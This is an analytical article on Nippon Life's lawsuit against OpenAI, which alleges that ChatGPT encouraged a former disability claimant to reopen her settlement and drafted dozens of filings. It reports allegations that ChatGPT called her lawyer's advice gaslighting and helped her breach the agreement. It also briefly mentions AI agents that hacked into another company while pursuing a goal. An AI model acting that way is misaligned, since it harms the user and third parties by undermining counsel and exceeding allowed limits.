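# The former disability claimant's ChatGPT-assisted effort to reopen her settlement with Nippon Life

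## The disability claim and the settlement of January 2024

In January 2024 Graciela Dela Torre, an Illinois resident, settled a lawsuit over disability benefits that Nippon Life Insurance Company of America had stopped paying her. A year later she went back to court without a lawyer to try to undo the settlement. According to the insurer, ChatGPT encouraged the attempt and drafted her papers. The episode became widely known in March 2026, when Nippon Life sued OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, over its alleged role.

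Legal news outlets reported on the suit within a day, including Bloomberg Law in *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026). Lawyers were still writing about it months later because of the legal question it raises. According to Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, it is among the first cases to raise the question of whether AI-assisted legal briefs amount to the unauthorized practice of law, which means providing legal services without the licence a state requires.

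The dispute has produced three lawsuits, all in the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois. Dela Torre filed the benefits lawsuit against Nippon Life in December 2022, and the settlement ended it. In February 2025 she filed a second lawsuit against two other companies, Davies Life & Health and Allsup, and in March she added Nippon Life as a defendant. Nippon Life filed the third, the OpenAI lawsuit, on 4 March 2026. *The Case Was Settled, But ChatGPT Thought Otherwise* (2026), a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, points out that Dela Torre is not a defendant in that lawsuit. Nippon Life seeks money only from OpenAI, but it also asks for an order barring OpenAI from giving her further legal help.

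### An insurer and an employer with similar names

The fullest public account of how the dispute began is Nippon Life (2026), the complaint that opened the insurer's lawsuit against OpenAI and set out its allegations. In it, Nippon Life says it sells group insurance to employers, including health, dental and disability cover. It is an Iowa corporation with its main office in New York, and its parent is the Japanese insurer Nippon Life Insurance Company, also known as Nissay. According to the complaint, Dela Torre worked for Nippon Express USA, a different company, which held a Nippon Life policy covering its staff.

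Much of the coverage misidentifies her employer. RollOnFriday's *ChatGPT practised law without licence and helped harass lawyer* said she worked for Nippon and claimed on its "in-house insurance policy". *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026), on Georgetown's law school website, called her a "former Nippon employee". The confusion probably arose because her employer and the insurer share the name "Nippon", a Japanese word for Japan that many unrelated companies use. PYMNTS, drawing on Reuters, correctly described her as an employee of a logistics company that Nippon Life insured, and the National Law Review also identified her employer correctly. Her reported job title, senior logistics coordinator, is consistent with this.

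Jiji Press made a smaller mistake in *Nippon Life Sues OpenAI over Legal Advice to Ex-Beneficiary* by calling Dela Torre a policyholder who had sued the Osaka-based insurer. According to the complaint, her employer holds the policy, she is a "member participant" in it, and she sued the insurer's American subsidiary.

Dela Torre's only tie to Nippon Life was the group policy, and the benefits lawsuit was about whether she still qualified for payments under it. The settlement therefore differs from one between an employee and her employer, in which the employee may give up claims about pay, dismissal or treatment at work.

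### The claim and the benefits lawsuit

Long-term disability insurance replaces part of a worker's pay when illness or injury keeps her from working for a long period. The employer usually buys one policy for the whole workforce. A worker who can no longer work files a claim with medical evidence, and the insurer decides whether her condition meets the policy's definition of disability. If it does, the insurer pays her at regular intervals for as long as she meets the definition, up to the policy's limit. The insurer can review the claim later and stop paying.

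Disputes of this kind are routine in the same court, the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. In *Krueger v. Reliance Standard Life Insurance Company*, a human resources employee who became unable to work applied under a long-term disability policy and ended up suing the insurer. The usual legal basis is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal statute that governs most benefits from private employers. The plaintiff in *Snapper v. Unum Life Ins. Co. of America* (2023), for example, sued under section 502(a)(1)(B), which lets a participant in a benefit plan sue for benefits due under its terms. A worker who sues under this section can generally recover unpaid benefits and establish her right to future ones, and the court may award legal fees, but she cannot get punitive damages or compensation for distress.

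Dela Torre applied to Nippon Life on or about 25 July 2019, and the insurer approved her claim on 2 August. *ChatGPT Posed as a Lawyer, Convinced an Illinois Woman to Fire Hers*, in IBTimes UK, described the matter as a workplace injury claim and dated the injury to August 2019. The complaint supports neither detail. August 2019 is when the claim was approved, and Nippon Life does not allege that her condition arose at work. An injury at work would ordinarily lead to a claim for workers' compensation, a separate system under state law, while long-term disability cover does not usually depend on where the condition arose.

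Nippon Life ended the benefits on 30 November 2021, nearly 28 months after approving them. Its stated reason was that she was no longer disabled under her policy's definition. The insurer may have thought her health had improved, or the policy may have begun to apply a stricter test. Under many group policies, a worker qualifies for the first two years if she cannot do her own job, but afterwards only if she cannot do any job for which she is suited. She can therefore lose her benefits even if her condition has not changed. The timing is consistent with a switch to a stricter test, but Nippon Life does not say in the complaint whether her policy included such a switch.

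Dela Torre sued on 14 December 2022, a little over a year after the payments stopped. Her complaint contained a single claim, that Nippon Life had violated the policy by ending her benefits. Her lawyers were Kevin Probst and Edward Dabdoub. After discovery, in which each side obtains documents and testimony from the other, the parties settled without a judge or jury deciding whether Nippon Life had been right to stop paying.

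### What each side gave and got

The parties signed the settlement agreement on 2 January 2024. In return for a payment, Dela Torre agreed to end the benefits lawsuit permanently and give up any further claim against Nippon Life over her disability policy or her claim under it. Nippon Life avoided the risk of losing the case, which could have meant paying her unpaid past benefits and perhaps monthly benefits for years.

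The amount Nippon Life paid in the settlement is not public. The insurer's complaint omits it and no press coverage reports it, so outsiders cannot judge whether Dela Torre made a good bargain. The $300,000 cited in many reports is the insurer's estimate of what it has spent dealing with her later filings, an expense it now wants OpenAI to reimburse.

The release, a contract term by which a person gives up specified legal claims, is the part of the agreement that matters most for what followed. By Nippon Life's summary, hers covered claims of any nature, "known or unknown", relating to the policy or the claim. Suppose that a year after signing she had found a medical report, overlooked by everyone, showing that she still met the policy's definition of disability in December 2021. She might otherwise have sued for the missing benefits, but the release would have prevented it, even if she had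 not known about that claim when she signed.

In describing a letter from Probst to Dela Torre, Nippon Life calls the release a "mutual specific release". "Mutual" ordinarily means that both sides give up claims, though the complaint contains no account of what Nippon Life gave up. "Specific" means that the release covers only a particular dispute, so Dela Torre could still have sued if, for example, a Nippon Life employee had later hit her car.

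The rest took three weeks. Nippon Life issued the payment on 12 January. On 23 January Dela Torre's lawyers filed a joint stipulation, a paper recording that both sides agreed to end the case, and on 24 January the court dismissed it with prejudice. A case dismissed with prejudice is over for good, and the plaintiff cannot bring the same claim again. (After a dismissal without prejudice she may refile.)

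Dela Torre's promise in the release and the court's order were now both obstacles to a new hearing. The promise is a matter of contract, and the agreement places it under Illinois law. A person can sometimes get out of either the promise or the order, but only on narrow grounds such as fraud. Nippon Life had already paid by then, so the main duty left under the agreement was not to reopen the matter.

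### Back in court without a lawyer

Dela Torre returned to the benefits lawsuit on 22 January 2025, two days short of a year after the dismissal. She filed a form to notify the court that she would now appear pro se, meaning without a lawyer, and a motion to reopen the case. In 2025, Pierga reports, people without lawyers accounted for half of new cases in the federal appeals courts, often because they could not afford one. Judges read their filings generously but expect them to follow the same rules as lawyers.

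Everything she filed from then on is on the court's docket, the public list of what happens in a case. Each item is a numbered docket entry. Her motion to reopen is entry 37 in the benefits lawsuit, and the ruling that denied it is entry 94. The numbers are a poor measure of how much one person has filed, since the judge's orders and the opponent's papers are numbered in the same sequence.

### The complaint as a source

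Nearly all press accounts of these events rest on Nippon Life's March 2026 complaint against OpenAI, which presents only one side of the case. Nippon Life wrote it to support its claim for $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

Nippon Life's complaint opens with the standard statement that it makes its allegations "on knowledge to its own actions and otherwise upon information and belief". Lawyers use "upon information and belief" for what the client believes to be true but cannot vouch for first-hand. This hardly matters for the history up to January 2024, because Nippon Life knows when it approved the claim, when it stopped the benefits and when it paid, and anyone can check the court dates against the docket. It matters more for what Dela Torre typed into ChatGPT a year later and how ChatGPT replied. The insurer was not a party to those conversations, and it cites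 no document when it recounts the chatbot's assessment of her lawyer's letter.

The drafting is another reason to treat the complaint with some care. One paragraph refers to the document as "this Counterclaim", and several refer to Dela Torre's second lawsuit as "the present lawsuit". Nippon Life probably wrote much of the text for use against Dela Torre in that case and later adapted it for OpenAI. If so, that would help explain why so much of a complaint against a software company concerns her anger and motives. One of the two lawyers listed at the end, Justin Wax Jacobs, is also the Nippon Life lawyer whom she had accused of forgery, an accusation that the complaint treats as harassment. Nippon Life also states three times that discovery closed on 1 February 2024, eight days after the case had closed. That date may have been a deadline from an earlier schedule.

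Still, a federal complaint carries more weight than a press release, because the lawyer who signs it certifies that its factual claims have supporting evidence or are likely to have it after further investigation. A court can punish a lawyer who signs carelessly.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit "lacks any merit whatsoever", according to the ABA Journal article *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. In May 2026 the company asked the judge to end the case, according to Law360's page for *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). The case was still pending when Kalish wrote about it on 9 October 2026, and no court had tested the allegations about ChatGPT. A ruling on OpenAI's request would not test them either, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would add up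 to a valid legal claim.

Dela Torre is not a defendant, so she has not had to answer the complaint line by line. Her account has to come mostly from what she filed in the other two cases.

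## Nippon Life's account: ChatGPT encouraged and drafted the challenge

Nippon Life traces Dela Torre's return to court on 22 January 2025 to a letter she sent her lawyer nineteen days earlier. The insurer says the lawyer gave her correct advice, but ChatGPT persuaded her to distrust him and then supplied the arguments and paperwork for a year of pointless litigation.

### From a letter to a motion, January 2025

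On 3 January 2025, a year and a day after signing the settlement, Dela Torre wrote to Kevin Probst, one of her lawyers in the benefits lawsuit. According to Nippon Life, she told him she believed that the terms resulted from possible errors or omissions of important facts and documents, and that she wanted to challenge the settlement or reopen the case. Probst replied on 7 January. He denied that there had been errors or that key evidence was missing, reminded her of the release, and explained that she could not reopen a case that the court had dismissed with prejudice. (Libatique, in *Nippon Life challenges OpenAI over role in settled claim*, has him advising only that more litigation was unlikely to succeed. In the insurer's own version his answer was a flat no.)

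Dela Torre then uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. Nippon Life says ChatGPT said that the letter invalidated her feelings, dismissed her perspective and deflected responsibility for her dissatisfaction. ChatGPT allegedly concluded that Probst's tactics amounted to gaslighting and were meant to manipulate her emotionally.

This exchange is the best-known part of the story. News reports quote a summary of it by Nippon Life's lawyers, which concerns only Probst's tone and motives. Nippon Life does not allege that ChatGPT, when it assessed the letter, told Dela Torre that Probst was wrong about the release or the dismissal. The National Law Review goes further than the insurer by asking whether ChatGPT crossed a line "when it told Dela Torre that her attorney's advice was wrong".

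Nippon Life says Dela Torre fired Probst and her other lawyers as a result of her interactions with ChatGPT, but gives no date. *ChatGPT on trial* (Curtis-Ives, 2026) includes "advising Dela Torre to fire her lawyer" among the things Nippon Life says ChatGPT did. The complaint does not allege that ChatGPT gave this advice.

Nippon Life says she was also using ChatGPT for legal help from about 7 January. She described the settlement agreement and its terms, mentioned that her lawsuit was closed, and asked how she could cancel the agreement and reopen the case. The insurer stresses this because it needs to show that OpenAI, through ChatGPT, knew about the contract.

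ChatGPT allegedly responded with arguments under Rule 60(b), the federal rule that lists the grounds on which a court may set aside a final judgment or order. One was that Dela Torre's former lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. Another was that the agreement itself reached her late and contained terms she had not known about when she signed. ChatGPT also wrote an introduction, a statement of facts and a request for relief, and Dela Torre filed the resulting motion on 22 January.

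Nippon Life's case is strong here. Fifteen days after her lawyer told her no, a woman with no legal training and, by then, no lawyer filed a structured federal motion that relied on specific sub-paragraphs of a procedural rule. She later defended ChatGPT to the court as a tool for people in her position. The insurer adds that the draft itself encouraged her, because it gave her the means to break the agreement. Without a document ready to file, she might not have acted on her wish to reopen the case.

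### A second lawsuit, begun a day before the ruling

The former claimant filed the second lawsuit on 12 February 2025, while her motion to reopen was still pending, and the court denied the motion on 13 February. Many press accounts reverse this order. Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI hit with lawsuit claiming ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed lawyer* (2026), a Reuters report, states that a judge denied her attempt to reopen the case in February 2025 and that she "then filed a new case". The ABA Journal and Curtis-Ives give the same incorrect order, while the National Law Review gives the correct dates.

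On 12 February she sued Davies Life & Health and Allsup, not Nippon Life. Allsup is best known for helping people apply for Social Security disability benefits. She accused the two companies of fraudulent misrepresentation, interference with her Social Security disability income, breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in another person's interest) and violation of an Illinois consumer fraud statute. Nippon Life says that ChatGPT drafted the complaint, but does not explain what either company had to do with her claim.

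She added Nippon Life to the new case on 10 March, 25 days after the denial. The usual version is therefore right that she pursued the insurer again after losing, but the loss cannot have been why she started the case.

Nippon Life regards the amendment as a second breach of the settlement, after the motion to reopen. It is arguably the clearer breach, because the motion asked the court for permission to resume the case, whereas the amended complaint sued Nippon Life over the same policy after a judge had turned her down. Nippon Life describes her claims inconsistently, saying in one place that she reasserted those from the benefits lawsuit and in another that she brought new causes of action related to the policy. By its summary of the release, the difference doesn't matter, because the release covered both kinds.

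The insurer also calls the amendment a tactic to "manufacture subject matter jurisdiction". Federal courts can hear only certain kinds of case, mainly those that arise under federal law and those between citizens of different states. Most of her claims against Davies and Allsup look like state-law claims, but a claim for benefits under an employer's plan usually falls under ERISA, a federal statute. Nippon Life does not spell out its theory, but it seems to be that adding the insurer could have given the court a reason to keep the whole case.

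On 29 January 2025, a week after the motion to reopen, Nippon Life mailed Dela Torre a demand for arbitration, in which a private arbitrator, rather than a judge, decides a dispute. The company does not say in the complaint what it wanted the arbitrator to decide. The arbitration was still open on 22 July, when she emailed the American Arbitration Association to object to it.

### The subpoena, the executive and the advertising motion

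Nippon Life's examples from the benefits lawsuit all date from early February 2025, when the case was closed and the judge had not yet ruled on reopening it. The company's basic objection is that no case was open for these papers to support.

On 3 February Dela Torre issued a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, and gave Nippon Life five days to comply. She wanted to know who had carried out surveillance for the company, and she asked for its surveillance reports, spending, internal reasons and legal communications on the subject. Disability insurers sometimes hire investigators to watch claimants, and a request for the reports would be unremarkable in an open case. Nippon Life objects that the time for exchanging evidence had ended a year earlier, that communications with its lawyers were privileged, and that none of the material was relevant to her motion. It sees the five-day deadline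 as a sign that she meant to burden the company. On 10 February she asked the court to recognise the subpoena's "relevance".

Also on 3 February, she filed a motion to introduce evidence of false advertising. She asked the judge to declare that Nippon Life had contradicted its promotional materials, and to let her investigate its marketing. The benefits lawsuit had contained only one claim, about the end of her payments, so the insurer says the motion would not have belonged in the case even if it had still been open. It also says she supported the motion with only opinion and conjecture.

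Four days later she moved to add Nippon Life's Chief Strategy & Operations Officer as a "named representative in the case" so she could question him under oath. Nippon Life says that he had played no part in her claim, that she knew this, and that the motion was an attempt to harass and intimidate him.

### Requests for judicial notice

In the second lawsuit she made requests for judicial notice, which ask a court to accept a fact without proof because it is beyond reasonable dispute, for example that 4 July 2025 was a Friday. Under Rule 201 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the fact must be generally known in the court's area or easy to confirm from a source that nobody could reasonably question. Nippon Life complains that she used these requests for contested allegations about her own dispute.

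Its main example is her request of 11 April 2025, in which she asked the court to notice four supposed facts about sanctions and misconduct:

- New York's financial regulator had found inadequate oversight, control failures and mismanagement of client data at Nippon Life.
- Nippon Life had been slow to tell people about a data breach involving EyeMed.
- Japan's Fair Trade Commission had ordered it in 2003 to stop deceptive marketing of cancer policies.
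- Japan's Financial Services Agency had found in 2008 that it systematically failed to pay benefits on one million policies.

Nippon Life says all four are false. It denies that the New York order contained those findings, but not that there was an order. In response to the Japanese items, it says it is an American company outside those regulators' authority. It concedes that its parent "may have been subject to regulatory actions abroad" but says Dela Torre grossly misrepresented them. Some items on her list may therefore have been based on real regulatory events. The request was still poor, because judicial notice is for facts that nobody can seriously contest, and Nippon Life contested every item.

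The court declined the request. Probably the most damaging allegation against Dela Torre is that she then told the American Arbitration Association, in her July email, that the court had granted it, and urged the association to halt the arbitration. Nippon Life says she knew this was untrue. A layperson can misread a court order, and the insurer offers no direct evidence of what she believed. But this was a statement to a third party about what a judge had decided, and it was wrong on a point she could have checked.

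### Motions against the insurer's lawyer

Dela Torre also sought sanctions against Justin Wax Jacobs, one of the two lawyers listed for Nippon Life on its complaint against OpenAI. She filed the motion on 21 May 2025 under Rule 11, which requires lawyers and litigants to have evidence for the facts they assert. Anyone seeking sanctions under the rule must first serve the motion on the other side and wait 21 days, so that the other side can withdraw whatever is wrong. Nippon Life says Dela Torre skipped this step.

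On 7 July the insurer asked for more time to respond to her pleadings because Wax Jacobs had been injured in an accident, and the court agreed the next day. Dela Torre responded that same day with a motion to make him supply verified proof that he was medically unable to work. She complained that the court had not shown her physical limits the same respect. Nippon Life objects that the court had already ruled, that courts do not normally demand medical records for a short extension, and that she was retaliating against an injured man.

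Later that month she accused Wax Jacobs of forgery, first in a request for judicial notice on 26 July and then in a motion for an evidentiary hearing on 30 July. Nippon Life says the accusation stems from her dispute over whether it had mailed and delivered its arbitration demand. The company says the demand reached her home on 30 January, and cites postal tracking records, photographs and her own earlier filings as proof.

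Several of these objections are persuasive even if one doesn't accept the insurer's view of her motives. Challenging an extension after the court has granted it can achieve little, and forgery is a serious charge to bring against a named lawyer without good evidence. However, this account of the filings comes from Nippon Life's complaint, which identifies their target as one of the insurer's own lawyers and does not attach the disputed documents.

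### How many papers she filed

In Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026), two lawyers at Brown Rudnick put the total at 74. Other accounts give figures as low as 30. The numbers differ mainly because Nippon Life splits its count across three paragraphs of the complaint without giving a total.

For the benefits lawsuit, the insurer counts 21 motions, one subpoena, and eight notices and statements after the motion to reopen, a total of 30. For the second lawsuit, it counts 44 motions, memorandums, demands, petitions and requests, and then 14 requests for judicial notice. The docket numbers it gives for the second lawsuit show that entry 47, a request for judicial notice about an arbitration clause, is on both lists. That leaves 57 distinct entries for the second lawsuit and 87 papers across both lawsuits, not counting the motion to reopen and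 her complaints in the second lawsuit.

| Account | Figure | How it relates to the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| ABA Journal and Pierga | 30 | Benefits lawsuit only |
| National Law Review | At least 44 | Treats the 30 papers as covering both lawsuits, and the 44 as the total |
| Kalish | Over 60, and a subpoena | Possibly 21 plus 44 |
| Bloomberg Law | 74 | 30 plus 44, without the 14 requests for judicial notice |
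| Curtis-Ives | 74 | The same total, though the article mentions the 14 requests separately |

Nippon Life objects to 87 papers, but Dela Torre also filed others. The filing in which she defended ChatGPT, entry 177 in the second lawsuit, is on neither list. The categories are also imprecise. Her request for judicial notice about regulatory sanctions is counted among the 44 rather than with her other requests for judicial notice, so she made at least 15 such requests.

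Nippon Life's claim that the 44 filings "serve no legitimate legal or procedural purpose" is too sweeping, at least on its own evidence. The insurer relies on one of them, entry 121, in which she allegedly conceded that the settlement was "final and enforceable".

Courts number docket entries in order, so the lists also show roughly when she filed. In the second lawsuit, 22 of the 57 listed entries come before the order of 8 July 2025 that gave Wax Jacobs more time. Another 27 fall between that order and the forgery motion of 30 July, and at least four of those seem to date from 8 July. Only eight come from the seven months between that motion and the lawsuit against OpenAI.

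Nippon Life describes a "deluge" of filings. The word is fair for most of July 2025, when she filed more than one paper a day, but over the following months she filed closer to one a month.

### Anger as the motive

Nippon Life argues at length that Dela Torre acted out of anger, citing the wording of her papers. In them, she repeatedly called herself a "disabled pro se litigant", accused the insurer of starving her financially, and said she had agreed to the settlement under duress. The insurer contends that she fully understood the matter was over, but wanted revenge and used the court to cost the company money and damage its name.

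Nippon Life needs this argument, which reads like an attack on her character, to support its claim of abuse of process. For that claim, Illinois law requires both an ulterior motive and an act in the use of legal process that is not proper in the ordinary course of a case. Nippon Life organises this part of its complaint under the headings "Ulterior Motive for Filings" and "Improper Acts". The insurer has to show that she was using the court for a purpose courts are not meant to serve, not just that she filed a weak motion.

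The evidence of motive is weaker than the evidence of improper acts. Someone who believes an insurer wrongly cut off her income is likely to be angry, but she is also likely to want the income back. The claimant's central requests were to reopen the benefits lawsuit and to sue over the policy, and recovering money is an ordinary reason to go to court. The papers aimed at individuals give Nippon Life stronger evidence of motive, because it is hard to see how medical proof from an injured lawyer could have restored her benefits.

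### A possible counterclaim against her

If Dela Torre abused legal process, Nippon Life could have sued her for it, and it may have prepared to do so. One sign is the stray reference to "this Counterclaim" in its complaint against OpenAI. A counterclaim is a claim that a defendant brings against the plaintiff in the same case.

The cross-references around it point to the wrong paragraphs. They direct the reader to paragraph 105 for a screenshot of ChatGPT discussing a nonexistent court decision, and to paragraph 83 for a section called "Serve all Parties". In the complaint as filed, the screenshot is in paragraph 73, and paragraph 83 introduces the improper acts in the benefits lawsuit. The numbers must come from a different document. The insurer also describes none of her filings after 30 July 2025 in detail, which suggests that it wrote most of this part in the second half of that year.

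It is less clear whether Nippon Life filed the counterclaim. Nippon Life does not mention filing one in its account of the second lawsuit, and neither do the press accounts. The docket of that lawsuit would show whether it did. Until someone checks, it is safer to say only that Nippon Life probably drafted a counterclaim.

The insurer also does not explain why it chose to seek its money from OpenAI. Nippon Life says Dela Torre described herself in her filings as impoverished. A large judgment against her might therefore have been impossible to collect. Suing OpenAI also let the insurer ask for a much broader order, which could stop ChatGPT from drafting court papers for anyone in Illinois instead of restraining only Dela Torre.

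### Three claims against OpenAI

On 4 March 2026 Nippon Life sued OpenAI Group PBC, which runs ChatGPT, and its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, on three grounds.

Tortious interference with a contract means wrongly causing someone to break an agreement with somebody else. Nippon Life must show that the settlement was a valid contract and that OpenAI knew of it. It must also show that OpenAI intentionally and without justification induced Dela Torre to break it, that she did so as a result, and that the breach caused a loss. The settlement's validity is the easiest of these to show, because the judge who refused to reopen the benefits lawsuit treated it as binding.

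Knowledge and intent are much harder to prove. Nippon Life argues that OpenAI knew about the agreement because Dela Torre told ChatGPT about it. It also describes OpenAI's automated monitoring and human reviewers, but does not allege in the complaint that any employee read her conversations. On intent, it argues that OpenAI built ChatGPT to keep users engaged so that the company could collect their data for training, and that ChatGPT helped her break the agreement to keep her using it.

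Nippon Life cites the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, under which persuasion "exerting only moral pressure" can be enough to count as inducement. To show that a programmer can be liable, it cites *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment*, a 2010 appeals court decision about software that played the game World of Warcraft automatically. This support is weaker than it sounds because the appeals court sent the interference claim back to the trial court without holding the programmer liable.

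Nippon Life also says that OpenAI did not bar users from seeking tailored legal advice through ChatGPT until 29 October 2025. It treats the delay as evidence of complicity, alleging that OpenAI knew all along that people used ChatGPT for legal work. The National Law Review dates the change to October 2024, which would put the ban in force before Dela Torre uploaded Probst's letter and would undercut the insurer's argument. By Nippon Life's date, at least 49 of the 57 listed papers in the second lawsuit came before the ban.

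The second claim is that OpenAI aided and abetted Dela Torre's abuse of process. It concerns the filings, while the interference claim depends on the settlement. The National Law Review notes that the court could rule on the second claim without deciding whether a chatbot can practise law. The insurer cites four decisions, none from Illinois, for the idea that someone who assists or advises an abuse of process shares the liability. They come from South Carolina, New Mexico, North Carolina and a federal appeals court in New York.

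These arguments are in some tension. To prove interference, Nippon Life must show that ChatGPT persuaded her to break the agreement, but in arguing abuse of process it describes a woman whose own anger "now fuels her litigation strategy". Both could be true if ChatGPT turned her grievance into a plan. But the argument that ChatGPT caused her conduct gets weaker as her anger explains more of it.

The third claim is unlicensed practice of law. An Illinois statute forbids any person to practise law without a licence, and the state's supreme court has defined legal practice to include preparing court papers and giving "all advice to clients" on legal matters. Nippon Life argues that ChatGPT did both for Dela Torre. Curtis-Ives considers this the most novel claim and the hardest to decide, partly because the statute applies to a "person", and ChatGPT may not count as one. The insurer tries to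 avoid this problem by directing the claim at OpenAI.

A second Illinois statute, enacted in 1917, bans corporations from providing legal services. Kalish calls it "the obvious fit" for a company whose chatbot allegedly gives legal advice, but Nippon Life did not invoke it and does not say why.

OpenAI answered in May 2026 that ChatGPT "is not a person" and uses no legal knowledge or skill, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. Nippon Life replied, according to Kalish, that if ChatGPT is a tool, its maker is responsible for it under ordinary product liability law, and that OpenAI showed its intent through the way it trained the model. The insurer also alleged that OpenAI knew of Dela Torre's chats because it monitored conversations, a more direct claim than the one in the complaint.

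Focusing on OpenAI's design choices is a better argument than the original one because it avoids having to show that ChatGPT had a state of mind. In the complaint, Nippon Life says ChatGPT was "aware" of the settlement, but also describes it as a program that predicts the most appropriate sequence of words. The insurer must still show that OpenAI intended this breach, or at least something close enough to it.

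Nippon Life later added evidence from an unrelated event, in which AI agents hacked into another company. OpenAI afterwards described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and "going to extreme lengths" to reach it. The insurer argues that OpenAI cannot describe its models this way and also tell the court that ChatGPT merely predicts words. The argument has some force as a criticism of OpenAI's consistency, but the event is weak evidence about Dela Torre's conversations, because a group of agents working towards a goal is very different from a chatbot answering one person's questions.

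### The money

Nippon Life wants $300,000 in compensation for costs, legal expenses and fees. In American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers, so defeating Dela Torre's motions would not by itself have recovered the money. The insurer also claims damage to its reputation but gives no separate figure for it.

It does not break down the $300,000. The sum averages roughly $3,400 for each of the 87 papers and the motion to reopen, which is plausible for work by commercial lawyers, though many of the papers may have needed no reply. It is unclear whether the total includes the arbitration, which Nippon Life started.

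The insurer connects the bill to OpenAI by arguing that Dela Torre could not have filed so much, so often, without ChatGPT. It says she had no legal experience and "purportedly suffers from physical ailments to her hands and elbows". The claim about her ailments is awkward for Nippon Life, which stopped her benefits because it had decided she was no longer disabled under the policy, and which elsewhere in the complaint dismisses her references to disability as unsupported. By writing "purportedly", it can use her condition without conceding it. The point about her legal inexperience is stronger, since a layperson working alone would probably have struggled to produce 27 court papers in just over three weeks.

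The $10 million is for punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, and is about 33 times the compensation claimed. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards significantly above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional, so the insurer might receive far less than it asked for even if it wins completely.

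Nippon Life also wants the court to declare that OpenAI broke the Illinois licensing statute, and to permanently bar it from helping Dela Torre and from practising law in the state. The ban on practising law could matter more to OpenAI than the money, because Nippon Life defines legal practice to include legal research, analysis and drafting for any user who asks.

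## Dela Torre's account: a flawed settlement and a tool for people without lawyers

Dela Torre seems to have blamed her own lawyers for the settlement more than she blamed the insurer. According to Nippon Life's summary of her motion to reopen the benefits lawsuit, she argued that her lawyers had pressed her to sign a blank signature page and that the full agreement had arrived late. She had already complained to Kevin Probst that important facts and documents might have been left out.

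### The signature page and the missing documents

By her account, Dela Torre signed the settlement under pressure, apparently without the full agreement, and found out later what she had promised. Lawyers often ask a client to sign the last page of an agreement separately and attach it to the final text afterwards, which saves time when the parties are in different cities. This does no harm if the client has already read and approved the terms, but her account suggests she had not.

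This story is hard to test because Nippon Life does not say which terms surprised her or when the agreement arrived. If she had the text by 10 January 2024, she had two weeks to object before the court ended the case, but she had no such chance if it came in March. Her correspondence with her lawyers would probably show when she received it, but it is not public.

The insurer says that she signed knowingly, but it took no part in her conversations with her lawyers, so it cannot confirm what they showed her. It has stronger evidence about what happened next, because it paid the settlement on 12 January 2024 and she wrote to Probst almost a year later. Someone who had discovered unwelcome terms soon after signing might have been expected to object sooner.

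Her complaint about omissions is separate. A person can know every term of a settlement and still regret it because a medical report missing from the evidence led her to accept too little. Nippon Life mentions this complaint only in describing her letter to Probst, not among the arguments in her motion, and does not identify the missing documents. Bayles (2026), in *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*, adds that Dela Torre wondered whether she had got a good enough deal. That is a natural guess, but the insurer's summary of the letter contains nothing about the amount.

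If her lawyers did coerce her, she might also have been able to sue them for malpractice. The release, as Nippon Life summarises it, protected the insurer and not her lawyers. She would have had to prove that they had failed her and that she would otherwise have ended up with more money. Nippon Life mentions no such lawsuit. Her main aim seems to have been to get the benefits dispute itself heard again.

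### What she alleged against Davies and Allsup

The second lawsuit had different opponents and, at least in part, a different grievance. Davies Life & Health is a third-party administrator, a company that handles insurance claims for others. The Missouri Department of Insurance's licensing record, *Davies Life & Health, Inc*, lists it as one, and the company's brochure, *Life & Health Solutions* (2024), advertises managing individual and group disability products as its speciality. Insurers may leave such firms to collect medical records and assess claims, so Davies may have worked on Dela Torre's claim for Nippon Life, though Nippon Life does not say whether it did.

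Allsup's Social Security work is also tied to private disability insurance. Many group policies reduce the monthly benefit by whatever the claimant receives from Social Security. If a policy provides $2,000 a month and Social Security pays $1,200, the insurer owes $800. Insurers therefore have a reason to want claimants to apply for Social Security, and some pay a firm such as Allsup to help them.

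An arrangement like this would explain why Dela Torre sued an administrator and a benefits adviser together, and why she accused them of interfering with her Social Security income. It would also explain her claim for breach of fiduciary duty, because a firm that represents someone before a government agency is supposed to serve that person's interests, even if an insurer pays the bill. This is a reconstruction, since Nippon Life lists only the names of her claims, not the facts behind them.

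Two other details in her filings suggest the same thing. On 29 April 2025 she asked the court to take judicial notice of matters "regarding arbitration clause and unauthorized third-party involvement", so she evidently objected to an outsider's part in her affairs. Her briefs also included arguments, according to Bayles, under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, a federal law that restricts how insurers and healthcare providers share medical information. She may have been unhappy about who had seen hers.

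The claims she had released were about money that Nippon Life owed or might owe under its disability policy. Social Security benefits come from the federal government under separate rules. If Allsup had mishandled her application and cost her a year of Social Security payments, that would be a different loss from the one Nippon Life's settlement paid for, and a promise not to sue Nippon Life would not obviously stop her from suing Allsup.

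It is less clear whether the release covered Davies. Releases often extend to an insurer's agents and administrators, and if Dela Torre's did, Davies could have used it as a defense for its work on her claim. Nippon Life's summary mentions only the insurer. The second lawsuit was therefore not clearly an attempt to escape the settlement when she first filed it, but it became one, at least in part, when she added Nippon Life in March 2025.

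### Her defence of ChatGPT

Dela Torre's best-known statement about ChatGPT comes from docket entry 177 in the second lawsuit. Nippon Life frames it as a confession, introducing it with the words "By her own admission". Bayles gives more of the context, reporting that Dela Torre protested in a September filing that Nippon Life was "demanding access to my private login credentials" as it pursued a $10 million claim against OpenAI. She said the claim targeted "a tool specifically designed to help individuals like me: pro se litigants" navigating the legal system without counsel.

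She was therefore objecting to a demand for her password. The objection was reasonable, because her login would have given the insurer access to every conversation in her account, including any about her health or family, and the insurer could have asked for only the relevant ones.

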